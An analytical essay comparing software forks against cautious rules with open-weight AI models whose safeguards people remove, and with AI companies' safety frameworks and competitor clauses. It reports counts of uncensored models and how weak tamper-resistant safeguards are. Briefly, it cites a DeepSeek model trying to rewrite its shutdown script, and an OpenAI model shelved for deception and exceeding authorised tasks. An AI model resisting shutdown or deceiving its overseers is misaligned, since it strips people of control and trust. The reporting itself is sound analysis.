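Suppose developers start 100 forks against cautious rules, and the original project gives way in 20 cases. Years later, people remember 15 of those 20 forks but only 8 of the other 80. Anyone who studies only the 23 remembered forks will find that the original project gave way in 65% of cases, when the true figure is 20%.

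More generally, let *p* be the share of forks that succeed, and suppose people are *r* times as likely to remember a success as a failure. The share of successes among remembered forks is then

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

In the example, *p* is 0.2, and *r* is 7.5 because people remember 75% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Even if people were only twice as likely to remember a success as a failure, a true success rate of 20% would look like 33%.

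A list of forks also leaves out disputes that ended before anyone forked. If maintainers in another 40 projects had dropped their rule as soon as somebody threatened to leave, the rule would have given way in 60 of 140 disputes, or 43%. Even a complete list of forks would therefore understate how often cautious rules give way, although famous cases exaggerate how often forks succeed.

The result also depends on what counts as one case. If each row of the table is one case, the looser side broadly got its way in five of six disputes. But Bitcoin's row contains five attempts to raise the limit, and none of them changed it for people who kept running Core. If each attempt counts separately, the looser side won five of ten.

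### What happened to 220 forks

One remedy is to look at many forks, including obscure ones. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) tried to cover every significant fork in the history of free software. In August 2011 they searched the English Wikipedia for "software fork", read through 1,500 pages by hand and found 220 forks. They looked up the reason for each fork and its outcome, mostly on the projects' own websites. They counted a project as discontinued if it had shown no activity since mid-2010.

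Their outcome table covers 218 forks. In 44 of these, developers were rescuing a project that its owners had abandoned or seemed likely to abandon. The right-hand column below leaves those 44 out because the developers weren't rebelling against a rule.

| Outcome | All forks | Without rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 (43.6%) | 95 (54.6%) |
| Only the fork continued | 65 (29.8%) | 21 (12.1%) |
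| Only the original continued | 30 (13.8%) | 30 (17.2%) |
| Neither continued | 19 (8.7%) | 19 (10.9%) |
| The two merged | 7 (3.2%) | 7 (4.0%) |
| Other | 2 (0.9%) | 2 (1.1%) |

When rescues are included, the forks outlived the originals more than twice as often as the reverse. Without the rescues, the forks did slightly worse than the originals. In both columns, by far the most common result is that both projects carried on.

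These figures don't support Wheeler's guess that most forks die. But Wikipedia's editors have little reason to mention a fork that ended after a month, so the sample is biased toward forks that lasted, though less so than a list of famous cases. If Wikipedia was three times as likely to cover a fork that outlived its original as one that died first, the real ratio would be about 7 to 30 instead of 21 to 30.

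Only 7 of the 218 forks ended in a merger. Of the five disputes in the first table that involved a fork, two (EGCS and io.js) ended in a merger, with the reformers largely in charge, but the survey suggests that these cases are unusual. Maintainers who lose developers to a fork are more likely to face a lasting competitor than a merger.

The survey also describes a case where the original project won. Linux developers kept their own version of the GNU C library, which supplies basic functions to other programs, until the GNU maintainers improved the original enough that Linux switched back. The GNU maintainers couldn't use the fork's changes, because it was unclear who had written them and the GNU project is strict about recording copyright. EGCS's developers had avoided this problem by continuing to collect signatures.

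The survey can't show how forks against cautious rules turned out. The most common reason for forking was technical (60 forks), usually that developers wanted a feature the maintainers wouldn't accept. For example, developers forked the chat program Pidgin because its maintainers refused to let users resize the box they typed in. Robles and González-Barahona put EGCS among the 29 forks whose founders wanted the community to have more say. They classed only five forks as experimental, meaning that a few developers wanted major changes and the rest preferred a more conservative approach. Many of those five had the original project's approval.

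### Fifteen thousand forks on GitHub

Zhou and colleagues had a much larger sample. In June 2019 GitHub listed 47 million forks, nearly all of them routine copies. To find the rival forks, the researchers wrote a program that looked for signs such as a new name, more than a year of activity, or patches from outsiders. It then discarded copies that had sent 30% or more of their commits back to the original and those with fewer than three stars, which users give to projects they find interesting. This left 15,306 rival forks. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and judged that 14 were probably mistakes.

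Of the 15,306 forks, 1,052 had copied a project that was already inactive. Among the other 14,254, the fork outlasted the original in 51% of cases and failed to outlast it in 44%. Both were still active in only 5%.

In the Wikipedia sample, both projects had survived in 44% of cases. Such a large gap between the samples suggests that the result depends mostly on which forks one counts. Projects mentioned in Wikipedia tend to be large and have many users, whereas a GitHub project with three stars may be one person's hobby, and its owner may stop for reasons unrelated to a fork. Zhou and colleagues also accidentally swap two of the earlier figures, which makes forks seem to have died more than twice as often as originals.

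Open source projects often die for reasons other than competition. Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, found that 628 of the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub had gone a year without a commit. They collected 154 explanations from maintainers of inactive projects. Thirty were about a stronger competitor, 30 about lost interest, 27 about lack of time, and only three about conflict among developers. The competitors were not necessarily forks, since two of the three maintainers quoted on this point had stopped because Google or Apple offered an alternative. So when an original project dies after a fork, the fork may have had little to do with it.

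The GitHub data also show that FFmpeg was unusual in taking code from its fork. Only about one fork in six ever exchanged code with its original after the split. In 1,555 cases only the fork took changes, in 588 only the original did, as was largely true of FFmpeg and Libav, and in 334 both did. Several of the 18 developers the researchers interviewed wanted to share more code but found it difficult once the two versions had diverged.

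More than half of the 18 people interviewed had not planned a rival project. They had made a copy to contribute to the original, and carried on alone when the maintainers didn't reply or rejected their changes. One heard nothing for two months, by which time other people were taking an interest in the fork. Most of the interviewees ran forks that were still active, so they can't tell us much about why forks fail. But their accounts suggest that slow reviews can lead contributors to start a rival project unintentionally.

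Many forks are started for reasons other than disagreement with the original project. Rocha and Businge (2022), in *Blockchain-Oriented Software Variant Forks*, examined 86 forks of ten blockchain projects and found that 56 existed to support a different blockchain or currency. Ten of the 12 forks of Bitcoin's code had created a new currency, while one of the nine forks of Monero, another currency, aimed to keep the old version going. The average success rate of all forks is therefore a poor guide to the success of the few whose founders were rejecting a rule.

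### Forks after licence changes

Forks against a company's new licence are closer to rebellions, because their founders object to a particular restriction. Foster looked at roughly 18 projects whose owners had changed the licence in this way and found five lasting forks, so most of the changes did not produce a lasting rival. All five forks followed decisions by three companies, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis.

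Foster then used GitHub's records and the employers of regular contributors to work out who had written the code in three of the disputed projects. Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose. Elastic's employees wrote 96% of the lines added to the search engine Elasticsearch in both the year before the licence change and the year after. HashiCorp's share of the lines added to Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, fell from 93% to 90%.

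Redis, a database, depended much more on outsiders. In the year before the change, 12 regular contributors from other organisations had made 54% of the commits. In the six months afterwards, none of them made five or more. Most had moved to the fork, Valkey. Eighteen of Valkey's 29 regular contributors had previously worked on Redis.

OpenTofu is harder to reconcile with the idea that a fork needs the original's developers, because none of its contributors had worked on Terraform before. In its first year it had 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the added lines. OpenSearch also began with few people who knew the code. Amazon paid for most of the work, and its regular contributors wrote 80% of the lines added in the first year and 63% in the year to September 2024. Companies that need a program badly enough can hire people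 to learn it. Foster, whose data end in September 2024, thought it too early to call any of these forks a success.

These cases suggest that a fork threatens a project's development mainly when the project relies on people it doesn't pay. A company that writes nearly all of its own code can keep an unpopular rule without losing its developers, though it may still lose customers. Elastic brought back an open source licence as an option in August 2024, more than three years after OpenSearch began. Foster's data don't show whether the fork led to that decision.

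### LibreSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

Events other than forks can also make maintainers change their rules. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that many websites used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL's code failed to check the length of a message, which let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites.

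Later that month, developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, announced a fork called LibreSSL. In *LibreSSL*, a talk from later that year, Ted Unangst said he would not have forked a project over "a missing bounds check". The state of the rest of the code had convinced the team. They deleted support for obsolete systems, removed features they couldn't check and slowed the addition of new ones to give attackers less to target.

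Unangst gave an example of why this helped. In May he removed part of the code for SRP, a way of logging in with a password, because it made critical functions too tangled to inspect. On 2 July OpenSSL's developers received a private report of a flaw in the code he had removed. He deleted the rest of the SRP code on 28 July, and three days later researchers found a worse flaw in that code. OpenSSL's developers fixed both flaws in an August release that changed almost 13,000 lines, and one of the fixes broke SRP.

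Despite this, LibreSSL won few users outside OpenBSD. Corbet (2021), in *LibreSSL languishes on Linux*, described its adoption on Linux as slow from the start. The Linux distributor Alpine adopted LibreSSL but returned to OpenSSL in January 2019. Void Linux (2021) also returned to OpenSSL, partly to get new encryption standards sooner and partly because so few other distributors were left to share the work.

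Gentoo had offered LibreSSL as an alternative to OpenSSL but withdrew support in February 2021. Gentoo developer Górny wrote that OpenSSL had improved so much that the original reasons for the fork no longer applied (*LibreSSL support discontinued*, 2021). Other programs increasingly relied on OpenSSL features that LibreSSL lacked, so Gentoo's volunteers had to patch those programs, which often delayed security fixes. Libav's caution had also left its users waiting for fixes.

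LibreSSL also had far fewer developers than OpenSSL. Packt's *Comparing OpenSSL with LibreSSL* reports that LibreSSL merged about 1,500 patches from 36 developers between late 2018 and early 2021, while OpenSSL merged more than 5,000 from 276.

Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had basically two developers and about $2,000 a year, according to Rich Salz and Tim Hudson of the OpenSSL team in *OpenSSL after Heartbleed*. Salz told Threatpost that someone who sent in a patch would "maybe get a response three months later". After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen companies to fund neglected software. By December 2014, OpenSSL had 15 team members, four of them full time.

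OpenSSL's rules became stricter as its staff grew. From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every change, and from 2017 two people had to. Development still sped up, with commits rising from about 46 a month to nearly 170 by Walden's estimate. Automated tests rose from 42 in the version current at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the 2018 release. Unlike Libav, OpenSSL had enough people to carry out an approval rule, because companies were paying for more staff.

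Some evidence suggests that users became safer, and such evidence is rare in these cases. Between 2014 and 2016 OpenSSL's developers disclosed 91 security holes, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. From 2017 to 2019 they disclosed 22, with an average severity of 4.2 out of 10, compared with 5.6 before Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed they had disclosed an average of only four a year, which would have made OpenSSL seem safe, but hardly anyone had been looking for holes.

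The fork came within weeks of the accident, so their effects are hard to separate. Salz and Hudson credited Heartbleed, which Hudson called "a wake up to the industry", and the published account of their talk doesn't mention LibreSSL. They had little reason to praise a rival, but the funding supports their explanation. Companies paid because the flaw had exposed their own servers, and the new staff made the other changes possible. LibreSSL's founders came from OpenBSD, so the fork didn't threaten to take away OpenSSL's developers.

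The fork may have had some influence on how OpenSSL's developers spent the money. In the 25 months after Heartbleed they deleted 315 source files, many of them for obsolete systems and insecure protocols. LibreSSL's developers had begun the same way. OpenSSL's developers may have been following their example, or they may have seen the same faults once they had time to look. Most of the reform probably came from Heartbleed rather than the fork.

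Matt Caswell of the OpenSSL team later told SecurityWeek that nearly all the initial extra funding had ended. But Walden found that the project was still using its automated tests and code-checking tools at the end of 2019, and that its code had kept getting simpler.

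## Modified copies of open-weight AI models

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. People who dislike the developer's restrictions can publish a version without them. These versions are the closest AI equivalent to software forks, though most have no maintainers or rules of their own, and few compete with the original for users. But many restrictions are meant to stop a small number of people from doing harm, and those restrictions can fail even if nearly everyone keeps using the original model.

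### What a copy contains

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how it responds to input. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them. Developers set them through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers while processing a huge collection of text or images. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that they usually don't get the training data. They never get the developer's computing power or its next model.

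A programmer who copies source code can read it, find the lines that impose a restriction and delete them. Nobody can read weights this way, but people can still change how a model behaves for a small fraction of what it cost to build.

An altered model also works as soon as someone publishes it and can remain useful without further work, whereas EGCS needed a team of developers because a compiler has to keep up with new processors and languages. But an altered model doesn't improve. When the original developer publishes a better model, someone has to alter the new one separately, and if the developer stops publishing, few of the people who alter models could build a successor. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more control over future versions than open source maintainers do, but very little over versions they have already released.

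Some developers publish their weights under licences that forbid harmful uses, a restriction the Open Source Definition would not allow. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who runs the model privately.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions, in August 2022. Version 2.0 followed in late November. For this version the company had used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said the purpose was to prevent child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. ("NSFW", short for "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.)

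The new version of Stable Diffusion made noticeably better pictures, but *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reported that the company's choices were controversial. One user quoted by Creative Bloq thought the decision about sexual content "should be in the hands of the end user". A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Many other users stayed with version 1.5, which they already had.

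Users also complained that adding artists' names to their descriptions no longer worked well for getting a particular style. Mostaque said the company had not removed those artists. It had replaced the component that interprets the descriptions, and the new one had learned from fewer pictures by well-known artists.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 7 December 2022. In its announcement, *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the first filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate pictures of people. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," it wrote. The new filter still removed adult content but rejected fewer harmless images. The company kept its rule but narrowed it, dropping a part that had mostly made the model worse at ordinary portraits.

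Even the stricter filter could not affect copies of version 1 that people already had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 1.x among models that other researchers had found were commonly used for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Users of old Node.js versions eventually had to upgrade to get security fixes, but an old image model keeps working as long as someone has a computer that can run it. Mostaque also acknowledged that users could train the new version on sexual images themselves, since adding content to a model is much easier than removing it.

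### Counting altered models

Most altered language models are on Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models. Researchers have tried to count the ones whose publishers deliberately made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of known examples and used machine learning to find others. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched names, labels and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company 10a Labs, also started with keywords, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates.

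| Study | Period | Altered models found | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | 11,598, out of more than 700,000 models | 15,461 per model on average |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | 8,608, out of more than 2 million | 43.1 million in total |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not reported |

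Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's figure, although they counted only about a third more models. A few very popular models may account for much of the difference, since the tenth most downloaded model on their list had more than 2.5 million downloads. Sokhansanj also lacked download figures for 837 models.

Neither figure measures how many people use altered models. Someone who sets up a new computer may download the same model again, and Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of separate users. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the altered models in Sokhansanj's count combined.

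Keyword searches can also pick up the wrong models. Sokhansanj's list included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean anyone removed a safeguard. But when he tested 20 of the models, they complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. Garcia and colleagues did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand.

Their report does show why taking models down has little effect. Other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, usually in a compressed form that runs on an ordinary computer. Three accounts had made 52% of these copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when new software made them much easier to produce, and about 338 a month after that.

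Later counts rely on how publishers label their models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 for July, using several labels. Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many similar ones remained. These totals are lower than 10a Labs' total, probably because the methods differ, so they don't suggest that the number has fallen.

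It is harder to find out how people use these models, because the models run on private computers. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended a modified model. They classified 25% of the projects as openly malicious, such as those built for fraud or hacking, and thought the rest could serve good or bad purposes.

### R1 1776 and political censorship

The restrictions people remove from open-weight models are not always safety measures. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On political topics sensitive in China, it often skipped the reasoning and either refused to answer or gave a stock reply favourable to China. *R1dacted* (2025) found that this happened even when people ran the model on their own machines, so the censorship was in the weights as well as on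 DeepSeek's website.

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. According to the model's page, *R1 1776*, the company ran its own tests on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects in several languages, and found that the model still did as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. In late 2025 the page showed about 57,000 downloads in a month, although the model has 671 billion parameters and is far too large for a home computer. Other people had already made further versions of it.

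Perplexity's page describes the model as "uncensored", so a keyword search for models without safeguards could easily include it. The counts above are therefore not reliable counts of dangerous models. R1 1776 also illustrates a drawback of safeguards that nobody can remove, because a method that reliably stopped people from altering weights would have protected DeepSeek's political censorship too.

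### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add filters that check each request and answer, but people who download the weights don't have to use those filters. Researchers have therefore tried to build lasting safeguards into the weights themselves, much as the FSF tried to prevent misuse of GCC through its design.

Attempts to make safeguards survive modification have had little success so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and found that none reliably kept its safeguards when someone modified it. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such defences often say they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but that the best ones have lasted only several hundred in independent tests. The more durable defences also tend to make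 the model less knowledgeable and fluent.

Filtering the training data has worked better for some kinds of harm. If a model never learns about a dangerous subject, just making the model more willing to answer won't give users that knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, and the effect lasted through a good deal of retraining. But a version of filtering that OpenAI tried on its open-weight model gpt-oss did not work. Filtering also does little to prevent simple behaviours such as abusive language. Researchers don't yet know whether it can remove the knowledge needed to attack computer systems while keeping the knowledge needed to defend them, since the two are much the same.

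A filtered model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Filters also discard useful material, as Stability AI found. One filter for biological risks added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents.

Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The documentation for six of them mentioned selecting training data for safety. None of it mentioned training a model to resist modification, and only OpenAI reported testing how dangerous its model could become after someone altered it. Developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders cannot tell.

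### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights. It might first offer the model as an online service or to a small group of testers, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes such a policy. The company, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, plans to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. It is also studying whether it can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

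DeepSeek adopted a similar policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company still intends to publish weights, but a model approved for its online service will need separate approval before anyone can download it. A test by the research organisation Concordia AI, published about a week earlier, suggests why the two decisions should be separate. One of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the company's filters on and 40% of the time without them, and people who download a model get the version without filters.

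DeepSeek will also compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much a release would add to what people can already do. But if the company approves any model that is only slightly more capable than its rivals' models, each developer's release will make the next one easier to justify.

Staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but the last stage, publishing the weights, is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

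### Arguments for and against open release

Many users want open weights for reasons unrelated to removing safeguards. Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data. Open weights also allow independent research. Casper and colleagues note that R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced ones.

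Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, according to NPR. A programmer who makes software for altering models told NPR that a very small group of companies currently decides what is acceptable. He thought that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". R1 1776 gives his argument some support, since DeepSeek's restrictions served a government's interests.

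The main argument against open release is that some of the harm falls on people who have no say in the decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Developers can't see when their models are used this way or block the people responsible.

It is less clear how much harm open language models add, because people misuse closed ones too. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. It warned against treating this as proof of safety while the models were improving so quickly.

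Open-weight models have continued to improve. On Amazon's private set of work tasks, Ergo scored 65%, compared with 85% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. But it beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 55% and 41%. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, people will be able to download models with those abilities roughly one generation after developers of closed models first have to guard against them.

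That delay may be useful. Security researchers told NPR that companies can use the most advanced closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good open models. This is a reason to publish weights later, though not necessarily to withhold them forever. But one developer can't create the delay alone because, as CFG points out, another company can freely publish a model as capable as one a more cautious company has held back.

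## How AI developers' safety commitments have fared against rivals

Competition also puts pressure on AI developers' safety frameworks. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. A permissive AI rival can train its own model without copying anything, much as LLVM's developers wrote their own compiler.

The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, so it matters which version a promise appears in and what reason the company gave for changing it.

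### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI development advanced faster than its safeguards.

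Anthropic's promise to pause at first hardly depended on what other companies did. The company reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, 16 months before it dropped the promise, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

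The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't mention that footnote, but it does give reasons for most of the other changes:

| Version | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months of improvements between full rounds of testing, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time models reached the level below | Dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels |
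| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft matters little to the threats concerned |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of rivals | Less careful developers would go ahead |
| 3.1, April 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research | To reflect the original intent better |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An independent trust may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
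| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Another new definition of automated AI research | The threshold had proved hard to define |

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for only one of the eight revisions, and version 3.2 made the policy stricter. But its stated reasons may be incomplete. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It may have sincerely concluded that the standard covered too much. It may also have been unable to meet the old version before the launch, in which case competition played a part not recorded in the changelog.

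### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February. Its argument for this version, which remains in the current text, is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, and gave up the promise before any rival had tested it.

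An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Keeping those safeguards is different from abandoning the policy, but it doesn't replace the promise to pause, which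 was meant for more dangerous models than Anthropic had at the time.

Anthropic replaced it with several weaker or more conditional commitments. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

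An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
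- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their safeguards and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but doesn't promise to delay.

If Anthropic and two competitors were each a few months from a highly capable model, and one competitor had weak safeguards, neither promise would apply. Anthropic would have no clear lead, as the first requires, and the competitor with weak safeguards couldn't show that its models were safe, as the second requires. The appendix therefore contains no promise to delay in what may be the most likely kind of race.

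Anthropic considers the threshold met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the overall rate of progress and further acceleration looks likely. The company measures progress partly by multiplying growth in computing power by improvements in efficiency. If each normally triples in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would produce two years' gains in one, or 81-fold.

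Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the judgement on expected future models and the company's rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document about Anthropic's newest model, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The situations in the appendix are therefore no longer remote. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

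### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI adopted its competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provide information to support that claim.

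The last condition offers little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more careful. The condition about overall risk gives more protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met. The requirement to announce the change is the easiest for outsiders to check.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle that danger through other policies. Its stated reason, like those for most of Anthropic's changes, was unrelated to rivals.

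In the February and September 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list steps it would have to take before relaxing a safeguard on these grounds.

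Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes if it couldn't reduce the risk. A model doesn't uniquely enable something that people can already do with a competitor's model, so the threshold could rise whenever a rival released a dangerous model. DeepSeek's new policy on publishing weights carries a similar risk.

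xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set numerical limits for its models, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. But it allowed xAI to release a model that did badly on one measure if the benefits outweighed the risks, for example if the model helped people defend against cyberattacks more than it helped attackers. This exception depends on the company's own view of the benefits, so xAI could use it even if every rival were more careful.

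### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. That month it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

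This is a clear case of a company giving up a planned release for safety reasons while racing its rivals. The company also had commercial reasons, since few customers want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about safeguards whose benefits go mostly to strangers, such as those against biological weapons.

Anthropic announced several measures of its own on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had raised its standards for training the next generation of models and had therefore delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for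 latest frontier model to address security* that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as keeping safety measures in step with development. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

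Anthropic paused alone nine months after arguing that it couldn't promise to do so, and nothing in the policy's appendix clearly required the pause. The two positions are compatible, because a company can more easily bear a short delay it chooses than an open-ended one imposed by a rule. But Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but this rise does not suggest that shareholders punished the company for caution.

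Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the pause as cover to race ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

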